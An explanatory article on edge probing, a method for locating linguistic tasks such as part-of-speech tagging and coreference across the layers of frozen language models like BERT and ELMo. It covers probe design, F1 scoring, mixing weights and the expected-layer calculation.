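# Edge probing: locating linguistic tasks in the layers of a language model

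## What a probe reads from a language model

Edge probing is a method for testing what a neural language model encodes about the grammar and meaning of a sentence. A researcher takes a trained model, keeps its weights fixed, and trains a small classifier to predict a linguistic label, such as "noun" or "subject of the verb", from the numbers the model computes for one or two stretches of text. If the classifier succeeds, those numbers carry information about the label. *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) applied it layer by layer to Google's language model BERT, and reported that the order of linguistic tasks across the layers roughly matches the order in which older language software performed them. Researchers have since argued about whether that order is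 real and, if so, what it means.

### Tokens, layers and vectors

Before a language model can process a text, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One such program splits "pineapples" into "pinea" and "pples". Each token then gets a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, from a lookup table. At this stage, called layer 0, the vector contains no information about the surrounding sentence. The word "bank" gets the same table entry whether the sentence is about rivers or loans.

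The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In nearly all current language models, these layers follow the transformer design, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. Each layer produces a new vector for every token. A 12-layer model therefore produces 130 vectors for a ten-token sentence, counting layer 0, and a researcher can train a classifier on any of them.

A transformer layer does two things. Its attention step computes, for each token, a set of weights over the tokens of the text, and uses them to blend information from those tokens into one vector. Its feed-forward step works on each token separately. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update, leaving out a rescaling step, as

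$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector of token $i$ at layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of attention and $f_i^l$ the output of the feed-forward step. Context can enter a token's vector only through the attention term, since the feed-forward step has no access to the other tokens. The plus signs matter too. A layer adds to the old vector and does not start afresh, so whatever an early layer wrote may still be there many layers later.

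### BERT and left-to-right models

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, described a base model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and a large model with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. They trained both on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia, mainly by hiding words. The training procedure picks 15% of the word pieces at random, replaces most of them with a blank marker, and adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the originals. Given "The Met is ___ soon", the model should use its final vector at the blank to predict "closing" or a similar word. BERT's attention runs in both directions because the words on both sides of a blank help to fill it.

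Left-to-right models learn to predict each next word from the words before it. In OpenAI's GPT, which came out the same year and which Devlin and colleagues chose for contrast, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens to its left. Such models are far better suited to producing text, and they now dominate. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) describes a research community that works on them almost exclusively, although BERT-base still had 90 million downloads in March 2025. The left-to-right restriction limits what a classifier could find. In such a model, the vector of "Met" in "The Met is closing soon" may contain something about "The", but it can contain nothing about "is closing soon", however many layers the model has.

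In the probing literature, "encoder" means the model under study, whether its attention runs in one direction or both. Tenney and colleagues use the word for GPT as well, although engineers often reserve it for bidirectional models like BERT.

### One ambiguous word

The sentence about the Met comes from *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023). On its own, "met" could be the past tense of "meet", but here a human reader can tell from "the" and "is" that it names a museum. Suppose a researcher runs the sentence through an encoder and keeps only the vector of "Met" from some layer. A small classifier, the probe, then predicts the word's part of speech from that vector alone, without access to "the" or "is". If it predicts "noun", and not by luck, the vector must contain information from the neighbouring words.

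*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) points out that many words almost always occur as one part of speech, so a probe can score well merely by recovering which word it has been given. Some words need context, such as "met", which is a verb in "They met at noon" but a proper noun in "the Met". The BERT versions that Tenney and colleagues probed ignore capital letters, so "Met" and "met" have the same entry at layer 0. A probe that gets only this entry must give both the same label, and one will be wrong. A probe that labels both correctly from a higher layer has drawn on context. Researchers make the same comparison over many examples when they compare a probe's score with the lexical baseline, which is the score of a probe that gets only layer 0.

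The encoder must also stay frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while the probe learns. By contrast, engineers using BERT usually continue to train the whole network on the task they care about. Tenney and colleagues explain in their BERT study that an encoder with adjustable weights could rearrange its vectors to suit the probing task. A good score would then reflect the new training rather than what the encoder had learned in its original training.

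Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, puts the set-up in general terms. The original model $f$ turns an input $x$ into vectors $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$. The probe is a second function,

$$g: f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$$

which maps those vectors to a predicted property $\hat{z}$, and researchers train $g$ on examples with known labels. The idea is older than BERT. Belinkov traces it to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. Much of the motive was that nobody could say what the numbers in these vectors stood for, and a probe at least ties them to something that linguists have a name for.

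### Eight tasks and the classical pipeline

The suite that Tenney and colleagues assembled covers eight tasks and goes beyond properties of single words, such as part of speech. In each task, the probe receives the vectors of one or two spans (runs of consecutive tokens) and predicts the label. The spans are in bold below.

| Task | Example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The **Met** is closing soon | noun |
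| Constituents | The Met **is closing soon** | verb phrase |
| Dependencies | The **Met** is **closing** soon | subject |
| Entities | **Napoleon Bonaparte** was the emperor of France | person |
| Semantic roles | **Mary** **pushed** John | agent |
| Coreference | **Barack Obama** is a former president; **he** lives in DC | same person: true |
| Proto-roles | **Mary** **pushed** John | aware of the action, among others |
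| Relations | **Mary** is walking to **work** | entity and destination |

Constituents are the phrases that make up a sentence, and dependencies link one word to the word it depends on grammatically. Semantic roles describe who did what to whom. They differ from grammatical functions. In "John was pushed by Mary", John is the subject but Mary is the agent. Proto-roles break a semantic role into separate yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the participant was aware of what was happening or continued to exist afterwards, and several can apply at once. Relation classification means identifying how two things mentioned in a sentence are connected in the world, for example as cause and effect.

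Before large neural models, language software handled many of these jobs with separate programs run in a fixed order, each using the output of earlier ones. This is the classical pipeline of natural language processing (NLP). In the version that gave the 2019 BERT paper its title, the stages are part-of-speech tagging, parsing (constituents and dependencies), entity recognition, semantic roles, and coreference. Engineers used a sequence because a parser works better when the verbs are already tagged, and a program that looks for a verb's agent works better with a parse. BERT's design doesn't include such a sequence. Its layers all have the same structure and are trained on the same task of filling in blanks, so any resemblance to the pipeline would have to come from training.

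### How F1 scores a probe

Tenney and colleagues score every task with F1 so that they can compare tasks. Plain accuracy is a poor measure because the probe makes a separate yes-or-no decision about every possible label. Their part-of-speech task has 48 labels, so a probe that predicted "no" for every label on every word would be right on 47 of 48 decisions, about 98%, without labelling anything.

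F1 ignores the correct "no" answers. It combines precision, the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the true labels that the probe finds. Say a test set contains 100 true labels, and a probe answers "yes" 90 times, 72 of them correctly. Precision is 72/90 = 0.80 and recall is 72/100 = 0.72. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.72}{0.80 + 0.72} \approx 0.76$$

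A probe that always outputs "no" finds none of the true labels, so it scores zero. Papers usually multiply the score by 100. The edge-probing papers use the micro-average, which pools the decisions on all labels before calculating the score, so frequent labels count for more than rare ones.

On part-of-speech tagging, Tenney and colleagues measured an F1 of 88.4 for a probe with access only to layer 0 of BERT-base, and 96.7 for a probe with access to all the layers. Layer 0 represents words without their context, so the word alone is enough for most of the score, and context adds at most the remaining eight points or so.

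### Why researchers asked about layers

Much of the interest in particular layers comes from work on ELMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that predates BERT by some months. ELMo has two recurrent layers, an older design that processes words one after another. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, found that a simple classifier labelled parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy from the first layer and 96.8% from the second. The second layer was better for identifying word senses, such as which meaning of "play" is used in a sentence, with an F1 of 69.0 against 67.4 for the first.

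Gaps of that size between two layers are weak evidence for a theory, but a follow-up from the same year is more persuasive. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) found the same trend in deeper networks of three different designs, including a six-layer transformer. Part of speech was easiest to predict from layers near the bottom, phrase structure from the same layers or higher ones, and the noun a pronoun refers to from layers near the top. They interpreted this to mean that lower layers carry local syntax, which can be determined from a few neighbouring words, and that higher layers carry relations over longer distances. The study left open which layers would be best for the other classical tasks and whether BERT would show the same pattern.

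### Readable, computed, used

Localization is the claim that a task belongs to particular layers. "Part of speech belongs to layer 3" could mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may be only weak evidence for another. Belinkov complains that the literature often uses words like "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them.

The most modest interpretation is that the label is readable at layer 3, meaning that a probe given that layer's vectors predicts the label better than a probe given the word alone. Probing tests this directly, but a failed probe does not prove that the information is missing, because the vectors may hold it in a form that this probe cannot extract.

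Claiming that the encoder first computes the label at layer 3 is stronger than claiming that a probe can read it there. A label can stay readable long after the layer that produced it, because each layer adds its output to a running sum. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this sum as a direct pathway from any layer to any later one. A label can also become readable before the encoder has computed it. Suppose layer 1 only copies into the vector of "Met" the fact that the previous word is "the". The probe can learn from its training examples the rule that a word after "the" is hardly ever a verb, and then correctly predict "noun" even though the encoder has supplied only the previous word.

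The strongest claim is that the model uses the label, so that its own predictions would change if the information disappeared from its vectors. A probe's score cannot show whether this is true. As Belinkov notes, researchers train the probe separately from the model, and the score does not involve the model's own task. Belinkov's review cites experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' vectors. To find out whether a model relies on a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information inside the model and see what happens to the output.

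## How edge probing turns a linguistic task into a test

Edge probing has to work for tasks as different as tagging a single word and matching a pronoun to a name. Tenney and colleagues rewrote all their tasks in one format so that they could use the same probe design for each.

### Writing a sentence as edges

Their paper uses the example of the verb "eat" with the object "strawberry ice cream". jiant's *Edge Probing*, the documentation for the software behind the study, gives the full sentence "Ian ate strawberry ice cream". "Ian" is token 0, "ate" is token 1, and "strawberry ice cream" covers tokens 2 to 4.

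A span $[i, j)$ starts at token $i$ and stops just before token $j$, so "ate" is [1, 2) and "strawberry ice cream" is [2, 5). A labelled edge consists of one or two spans and a set of labels $L$:

$$\{s^{(1)}, s^{(2)}, L\}$$

Here the first span is the verb, the second is "strawberry ice cream", and the label the probe must predict is Arg1. This label comes from PropBank, an annotation scheme that numbers the participants of each verb. Arg0 is the agent, in this case Ian, and Arg1 is the patient, the person or thing the action affects.

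Some tasks, such as constituent labeling, need only one span. In the ice cream sentence, [2, 5) is a noun phrase and [1, 5) is a verb phrase. An edge can also have several labels, as with proto-roles, or none. The edges of a sentence form a graph over its words, and the probe predicts each edge's labels independently.

### Annotators supply the spans

Researchers give the probe the correct spans, known as gold spans, in both training and testing. Given that "strawberry ice cream" is a phrase and that it belongs with "ate", the probe only has to name the relation between them. A parser or semantic-role system also has to find the spans, so Tenney and colleagues warn that their scores are not comparable with those of such systems. They chose the easier version to isolate what the vectors contain.

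An edge probe starts with the pairs of spans already chosen, so it skips finding spans, which is a large part of the work. The system in *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2017) has to find its own. A text of $T$ words has $T(T+1)/2$ possible spans, which is 15 for the ice cream sentence and more than 100,000 for a 454-word document, the average length in the system's training data. The system must discard most of these spans before comparing pairs, because comparing them all would take too much computation.

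A more recent experiment withheld the gold spans. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), Griffiths and Musolesi gave frozen left-to-right models a question such as "Who took a walk?" followed by a sentence, and trained a linear probe to mark the first and last token of the answer. The F1 score, here a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, was between 36 and 45 depending on model size, compared with 24 to 26 for untrained networks of the same design. With gold spans, an edge probe on BERT-large scores 92 on semantic roles. The missing spans cannot explain the whole difference, because these models were tiny, with at most 57 million weights outside the embeddings, and scored only 45 to 66 even when trained in full on the task.

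### Matching the spans to the model's tokens

Annotators and encoders divide text differently. In "I don't like pineapples.", the annotators' version has "pineapples" as a single token, [4, 5). If the encoder's tokens are "pinea" and "pples", the span has to become [4, 6). (The paper prints [5, 7), but that would cover "pples" and the full stop.)

Tenney and colleagues automated the conversion with a program that aligns the two versions of the sentence byte by byte, using Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The new boundaries are the first and last model tokens that overlap the original span. A wrong boundary would give the probe the wrong vectors, and the resulting drop in score would look like a weakness of the encoder.

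### From vectors to a label

The frozen encoder now produces a vector $e_i$ for each token. In the best-scoring version for BERT, $e_i$ is a weighted average of that token's vectors at all layers, with weights learned alongside the probe. The probe first shrinks each vector to 256 numbers with a learned linear map:

$$e_i^{(k)} = A^{(k)} e_i + b^{(k)}$$

where $k$ is 1 for the verb's span and 2 for the span of "strawberry ice cream". Each span has its own map, since what matters about a verb may differ from what matters about its object. The shrinking also makes encoders easier to compare, because their vectors range from 768 to 2,048 numbers in this study. For vectors of 768 numbers, the two maps alone contain about 394,000 adjustable weights, so the probe is small only next to the encoder.

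"Strawberry ice cream" has at least three vectors and "ate" may have only one, but the next step needs inputs of a fixed length. The probe therefore reduces each span to one vector by attention pooling. It computes a score for every token in the span, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum:

$$z_i^{(k)} = W_{att}^{(k)} e_i^{(k)}, \qquad a_i^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(z_i^{(k)})}{\sum_{j \in s^{(k)}} \exp(z_j^{(k)})}, \qquad r^{(k)} = \sum_{i \in s^{(k)}} a_i^{(k)} e_i^{(k)}$$

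Suppose the scores for "strawberry", "ice" and "cream" are 0.5, 0.2 and 1.8. The weights are then about 0.18, 0.14 and 0.68, so the vector for the phrase consists mostly of the vector for "cream". The method comes from Lee and colleagues, who wanted their system to find the main word of a phrase without a parser. In their system, the learned weights correlated strongly with traditional definitions of the head word.

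The probe then joins the two span vectors end to end, which gives 512 numbers, and passes them through a two-layer network (MLP). The output is one probability for each possible label $\ell$:

$$h = \mathrm{MLP}([r^{(1)}, r^{(2)}]), \qquad p_\ell = \sigma(Wh + b)_\ell$$

The sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Semantic role labeling systems usually use a softmax here instead, which makes the probabilities of all labels sum to one, so raising the probability of Arg1 lowers the total for the other labels. Using one sigmoid per label lets the same probe handle edges with several labels or none, and lets researchers score a group of labels on its own.

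Training minimizes the binary cross-entropy, which for one edge is

$$-\sum_{\ell} \left[ y_\ell \log p_\ell + (1 - y_\ell) \log (1 - p_\ell) \right]$$

where $y_\ell$ is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. For the ice cream edge, $y$ is 1 for Arg1 and 0 for the other 65 semantic-role labels. A probability of 0.9 for Arg1 adds only 0.11 to the loss, whereas a probability of 0.1 would add 2.30. The optimizer adjusts the probe's weights to bring the total down. Tenney and colleagues checked each probe on held-out data every 1,000 steps, or every 100 for the smallest datasets, and stopped after 20 checks without improvement.

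Later studies have changed parts of this design. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) dropped the pooling and the two-layer network. It fed the first piece of each word directly to a linear classifier and learned separate layer weights for the two spans. The simpler classifier was meant to reduce the risk that the probe would learn the task by itself, a problem other researchers have studied with control tasks. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) builds on the framework to compare the information about analogies that probes can extract with the answers models give when prompted.

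### Why only the encoder can supply context

The probe pools only the vectors inside each span, so any context must come from the encoder, as it did for "Met". In the ice cream example, the probe doesn't receive the vector for "Ian", and it doesn't receive the distance between the spans or their order as inputs.

This matters most when word order decides the role. Griffiths and Musolesi point out that an embedding table gives each word the same vector in "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog", so a probe on layer 0 cannot identify which of the two did the biting.

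Many earlier studies probed a single vector for the whole sentence. Tenney and colleagues observe that this makes it hard to tell whether the information the probe found was at the words of interest or spread across the sentence.

### Where the labels come from

Five of the eight tasks use OntoNotes 5.0, a large collection of news, broadcast conversation, web text, telephone calls and Bible translation. The project aimed for at least 90% agreement between annotators at each level of annotation (Weischedel, Pradhan and colleagues, 2012, *OntoNotes Release 5.0*). Some disagreement therefore remains in the labels, so a perfect score would not mean perfect knowledge of grammar.

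OntoNotes has no dependencies, proto-roles or relations of the required kind, so these come from other datasets. The proto-roles come from two, SPR1 and SPR2. For coreference, Tenney and colleagues added a small set of hard cases modelled on the Winograd schema, a test in which a reader cannot tell from grammar alone what a pronoun refers to. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", a reader needs some sense of people's motives to work out that "they" means the characters.

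The paper's table of dataset sizes contains errors, according to jiant, so the counts below are jiant's corrected ones. Each training target is one edge for the probe to label.

| Task | Source | Labels | Training targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | OntoNotes 5.0 | 48 | 2,070,382 |
| Constituents | OntoNotes 5.0 | 30 | 1,851,590 |
| Semantic roles | OntoNotes 5.0 | 66 | 598,983 |
| Coreference | OntoNotes 5.0 | 2 | 207,830 |
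| Dependencies | English Web Treebank | 49 | 203,919 |
| Entities | OntoNotes 5.0 | 18 | 128,738 |
| Proto-roles (SPR1) | Penn Treebank | 18 | 7,611 |
| Relations | SemEval 2010 Task 8 | 19 | 6,851 |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | English Web Treebank | 20 | 4,925 |
| Winograd coreference | Definite Pronoun Resolution | 2 | 1,787 |

The part-of-speech probe has about 270 times as many training targets as the SPR1 probe. With two million examples, a probe can learn much about which words take which tags, and many of the same words may appear in the test set. Scores of 97 on parts of speech and 86 on proto-roles therefore don't show that the encoder is better at parts of speech. Comparing two sets of vectors on the same task is safer because the probe has the same training data in both cases.

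For coreference, OntoNotes marks only the pairs of mentions that refer to the same thing, so Tenney and colleagues treated all other pairs as negative examples. They reported F1 for the positive label only.

### What context added in the first study

Tenney and colleagues tested four families of encoder: CoVe, ELMo, GPT, and both sizes of BERT. CoVe has two recurrent layers taken from a system that translates English into German, and ELMo was trained to predict words in both directions.

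Each encoder had its own lexical baseline. For GPT and BERT, the baseline probe received the word-piece embeddings. For ELMo, it received layer 0, which is built from the letters of each word, and for CoVe, it received GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors.

The separate baselines matter because they show how much of each encoder's score comes from context. Averaged over the tasks, CoVe rose from 69.1 to 78.1 and ELMo from 75.4 to 84.4. Both gained about nine points from context, and ELMo's 6.3-point lead was already there at layer 0. GPT rose from 73.0 to 84.4 and BERT-base from 75.1 to 86.3. BERT-large had the best average, and the table below shows its scores in full. The middle column is for a probe that gets the top layer together with layer 0, and the last is for a probe that gets the weighted average of all layers.

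| Task | Layer 0 only | Top layer and layer 0 | All layers mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.5 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | 69.0 | 80.1 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | 80.2 | 91.5 | 95.4 |
| Entities | 91.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | 76.5 | 88.2 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | 75.7 | 89.6 | 91.4 |
| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 79.6 | 85.1 | 85.8 |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | 81.6 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
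| Winograd coreference | 53.0 | 53.8 | 61.4 |
| Relations | 56.2 | 77.6 | 82.4 |

Context raised the constituent score from 69.0 to 87.0 and the OntoNotes coreference score from 75.7 to 91.4. It raised the SPR2 score by only 2.5 points, from 81.6 to 84.1, with a margin of error of about one point on each score. Because a high baseline leaves less room for improvement, the share of the remaining error that context removed is a useful measure. That share was 74% for part of speech (8.8 of a possible 11.9 points), 65% for coreference, 58% for constituents, and only 14% for SPR2.

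Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helps mainly with syntax and comparatively little with meaning. Their results on semantic roles support this conclusion. BERT-large gained 18.3 points on core roles such as Arg0 and Arg1, which are closely tied to subject and object, and 10.0 points on non-core roles such as purpose and cause, although the baselines were almost identical.

The conclusion fits ELMo better than BERT-large, though. ELMo gained 8.7 points on OntoNotes coreference, while BERT-large gained 15.7, about as much as on dependencies. Relation classification, which the designers meant as a test of meaning, has the largest gain in the table. Tenney and colleagues suspected that a probe could do well on this task by spotting key words, since "caused" anywhere in a sentence indicates a cause-and-effect relation. They added an unordered list of the sentence's words to ELMo's lexical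 baseline, which closed more than 70% of the gap to the full encoder. A large gain from context can therefore come from recognizing a single word.

The Winograd result is too noisy to be strong evidence. BERT-large averaged 61.4, but the test set has only 949 targets, and individual runs ranged from the mid-50s to the high 60s.

All these numbers also depend on the details of the probe and the scoring. In *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran the same eight tasks on BERT-base, T5 and a version of Llama-3-8B with bidirectional attention. Their basic probe for BERT scored 26.2 on semantic roles, while Tenney and colleagues had measured 91.3 for the same encoder. But Zhou and colleagues used the final layer and only the first token of each span, their data had 138 role labels instead of 66, and they reported macro F1, which averages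 the scores of all labels equally, so a rare role counts as much as Arg1.

### Two controls on ELMo

A gain over the lexical baseline shows that the encoder has added information from context, but not that it learned which context to use during training, or that the information came from distant words. Tenney and colleagues ran a control on ELMo for each of these questions.

To measure the effect of training, they kept ELMo's learned layer 0 and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices. (A square matrix of this kind rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length.) This network still passes information from word to word, because its recurrent design does so whatever the weights. It did significantly better than the lexical baseline, since a probe can make some use of neighbouring words even when random weights have mixed them together. Overall, the learned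 weights accounted for over 70% of ELMo's improvement over that baseline, and the rest needed no training above layer 0.

*Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019) seems to contradict this, but differences in set-up could explain the disagreement. Liu, Gardner and colleagues trained linear probes on a completely untrained ELMo and found that its upper layers did much worse than its layer 0, averaging about 39 against 52. Trained ELMo averaged 79 at its first layer. The network in the orthonormal control kept its trained word vectors, and the probe could mix these with the random layers, so it always had word information that the random layers had not altered.

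To test the role of distance, Tenney and colleagues left out the encoder and gave the probe some context directly. They replaced the probe's projection step with a convolution, a learned filter that combines each word's layer 0 vector with those of its neighbours. This closed 72% of the average gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo when the filter included one word on each side, and 79% when it included two.

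The wider filter matched ELMo on constituents and reached 80 to 90% of ELMo's performance on part of speech, dependencies and core roles. Much of what looks like knowledge of sentence structure can therefore be predicted from a window of five words. But the filter learns from the task's own labels, so its success shows that nearby words are enough, not that ELMo relies on them.

ELMo's advantage was larger on coreference, non-core roles and proto-roles, where the relevant words are often further apart. The advantage also grew with distance when the researchers sorted the dependencies within a single task by length. ELMo's F1 score was only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for neighbouring words, while the scores of the convolution and the random network fell rapidly.

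### Why mixing the layers beat using the top one

Engineers often used an encoder's top layer as its output. For GPT and BERT, Tenney and colleagues compared the top layer, joined to layer 0, with a learned average of all layers. The learned average scored higher by 1.2 points for GPT, 1.5 for BERT-base and 3.1 for BERT-large. On BERT-large, it raised the constituent score from 80.1 to 87.0. BERT-base, however, did slightly better on part of speech with the top layer, at 97.0 against 96.7.

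The larger, 24-layer BERT model averaged lower than the smaller one when the probe used only the top layer (84.2 against 84.8), but a point higher when it used a mix of all layers. The larger model's extra information was evidently below the top layer. Tenney and colleagues inferred that the most relevant information was in the intermediate layers, and they cited earlier work suggesting that top layers may be too specialized in predicting words.

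Liu and colleagues reached a similar view by probing each layer separately. In the transformers they tested, the best layer varied by task and was usually near the middle, and a mix of layers beat the best single layer on most tasks. In the recurrent versions of ELMo, the first layer was consistently best and usually beat the mix. They also retrained the word-prediction step on each layer of three versions of ELMo, one of them a transformer. Layers that were better for predicting words tended to be worse for the linguistic tasks, which fits the idea that the top layers specialize.

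A probe on the mixed layers of BERT-large draws on 25 sets of vectors and returns one score for the task. That score measures how well the probe predicts the labels from all 25 sets together, but it does not separate the contribution of layer 3 from that of layer 20.

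## How the expected layer is calculated

In their BERT study, Tenney and colleagues used two calculations to separate the contributions of the layers. For the center of gravity, they trained a probe on all the layers and averaged the layer numbers, using the weights the probe learned for each layer. For the expected layer, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by how much the score rose when that layer was added.

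### The weights and their center of gravity

The learned average of the layers comes from ELMo. For each token $i$, the probe computes

$$e_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell \, h_i^{\ell}, \qquad s_\ell = \frac{\exp(w_\ell)}{\sum_{k=0}^{L} \exp(w_k)}$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the token's vector at layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the number of the top layer. The raw weights $w_\ell$ can be any numbers. The second formula, a softmax, turns them into the scalar mixing weights $s_\ell$, which are positive and sum to one. Each task has its own set of weights, and the probe applies the same set to every token in every sentence. For BERT-large, the mix adds only 26 adjustable numbers to the probe: 25 raw weights and the scale factor $\gamma$.

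Suppose an encoder has layers 0 to 4, and training ends with raw weights of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0. Layer 3 then has a mixing weight of about 0.40, and the other layers have about 0.15 each.

The scale factor multiplies the whole mix, so it doesn't change the layers' relative weights. It is included because the encoder's vectors may be too large or too small for the network that receives them. Peters and colleagues found that when they used only ELMo's top layer, training for semantic role labeling failed completely without the scale factor.

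The center of gravity is the average layer number under the mixing weights:

$$C = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\ell$$

In the four-layer example, the expected layer is 2.26. Tenney and colleagues interpret a higher value to mean that higher layers capture the information needed for the task.

A center of gravity near the middle of the range can come from very different weightings. If all 25 layers of BERT-large have the same weight, 0.04, the center of gravity is 12, so a value near 12 may mean only that the probe weights all layers about equally. (For BERT-base, equal weights give 6.) The center of gravity is also 12 if the probe puts all its weight on layer 12 or splits it equally between layers 0 and 24.

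Nearly equal weights can also result from the training procedure. Peters and colleagues sometimes added a penalty on large raw weights, and a strong penalty reduced the mix to a plain average. The scores hardly changed. On a question-answering test, ELMo scored 85.0 with the strong penalty and 85.2 with a weak one that let the weights vary. ELMo has only three layers, so this result may not hold for BERT, but when a score depends so little on the weights, training only weakly favors one set over another.

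### Why a large weight need not mean more information

Tenney and colleagues treat a high weight as evidence that a layer holds more information about the task. One problem is that neighbouring layers resemble each other, because each layer adds its output to a running sum. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), which trains probes on much newer models, uses only every second layer for this reason.

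If layers 11 and 12 had identical vectors, a probe would compute the same mix whether it put a weight of 0.4 on layer 11 and none on layer 12, the reverse, or 0.2 on each. The data could determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it. Neighbouring layers in a real model differ a little, so the data favour some division, but perhaps only weakly.

A layer's contribution to the mix depends on its weight multiplied by the length of its vectors. If the vectors at layer 0 are a tenth as long as those at layer 8, layer 0 needs ten times the weight to contribute equally.

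Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, found a case like this in XLNet, a language model related to BERT. They measured vector lengths on 500 tokens and found that XLNet's layer 0 vectors were far shorter than those in its other layers. Earlier researchers had concluded that XLNet relied heavily on layer 0 for coreference because a probe gave that layer a large weight. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the large weight compensated for the short vectors. BERT's vectors vary much less in length, but Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even small differences could affect the weights.

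They suggest normalizing every layer's vectors before mixing them. Peters and colleagues had already found that this sometimes improved ELMo's scores. In AllenNLP, a software library that implements the mix, normalization is off by default.

Normalizing the layers does not make their weights a good guide to each layer's score, at least in speech models. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024) normalized the layers of two large speech encoders, trained a weighted mix of them for each of five tasks, and then tested every second layer on its own. The rank correlation between a layer's weight and its score, which would be 1 if the two orders matched, was 0.39 for recognizing speech sounds, 0.49 for identifying speakers and 0.37 for recognizing emotions. It was 0.71 for removing noise and −0.69 for converting one voice into another, where better layers tended to have lower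 weights.

The weights may be meaningful even if they correlate only weakly with how well each layer does on its own. A layer that does poorly alone may still deserve a high weight because it adds information the other layers lack. But measuring how well a single layer does requires testing that layer separately.

### Adding one layer at a time

Mixing weights are also limited because they are parameters of the probe and do not describe a distribution over examples, as Tenney and colleagues point out. Normalization cannot fix this. For example, a weight of 0.3 on layer 8 does not mean the probe needs layer 8 for 30% of the words.

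To find out how many layers a correct prediction needs, Tenney and colleagues trained a separate probe for each depth. The first probe uses only layer 0, and its score, $S_0$, is the lexical baseline. The next mixes layers 0 and 1 and scores $S_1$, and so on up to $S_L$, the score of the probe with all the layers. These are the cumulative scores. BERT-large requires 25 probes for each task, or 200 for the eight tasks. Each probe learns its own mixing weights. An extra layer adds only one raw weight, so the probes are all about the same size and a rise in the score is unlikely to come from a larger classifier.

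The differential score is the change from one depth to the next:

$$\Delta_\ell = S_\ell - S_{\ell-1}$$

Tenney and colleagues use cumulative probes, which have access to every layer up to a given one. Training one probe on each layer by itself and looking for the best layer would be simpler, but the information about a span may be spread over several layers, and the encoder may discard some of it higher up. Suppose the vector of "Met" at layer 2 contains the fact that the previous word is "the", and by layer 5 the encoder has overwritten this with something about "closing". A probe on layer 5 alone could do worse than a probe on layer 2 alone, although layer 5 has added something useful. The cumulative probe at layer 5 can combine both pieces of information.

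*Derivational Probing* (2025) applies the expected layer to a probe that reconstructs a sentence's parse tree from the distances between word vectors. Earlier studies that used this type of probe on one layer at a time found that scores peaked in the middle of the model and then declined. With cumulative mixing, BERT's average score levelled off around the middle instead of declining, which *Derivational Probing* attributes to the mixing.

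This design gives a layer no credit for repeating what lower layers already supplied. If layers 3 and 7 are equally good for a task, the gain is credited to layer 3, and the differential score of layer 7 may be zero. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) proposed a family of metrics that separately measure how much information a layer gains over the one before it and how much the layer contributes to the model's overall performance.

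### The average over the gains

The expected layer weights each layer number by its differential score:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

The intermediate scores in the denominator cancel, leaving $S_L - S_0$, the total gain from context. On their conference poster, Tenney and colleagues write the center of gravity in the same form, as a weighted sum of layer numbers divided by the sum of the weights.

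Take an invented encoder with four layers and cumulative scores of 0.60, 0.80, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.90. The differential scores are 0.20, 0.06, 0.04 and 0, so

$$E = \frac{1 \times 0.20 + 2 \times 0.06 + 3 \times 0.04 + 4 \times 0}{0.30} = \frac{0.44}{0.30} \approx 1.47$$

Two thirds of the gain comes at layer 1, which keeps the average low. The calculation treats the step from layer 1 to layer 2 as equal to the step from layer 3 to layer 4. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) object in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* that layer numbers give only the order of the layers, not the distances between them.

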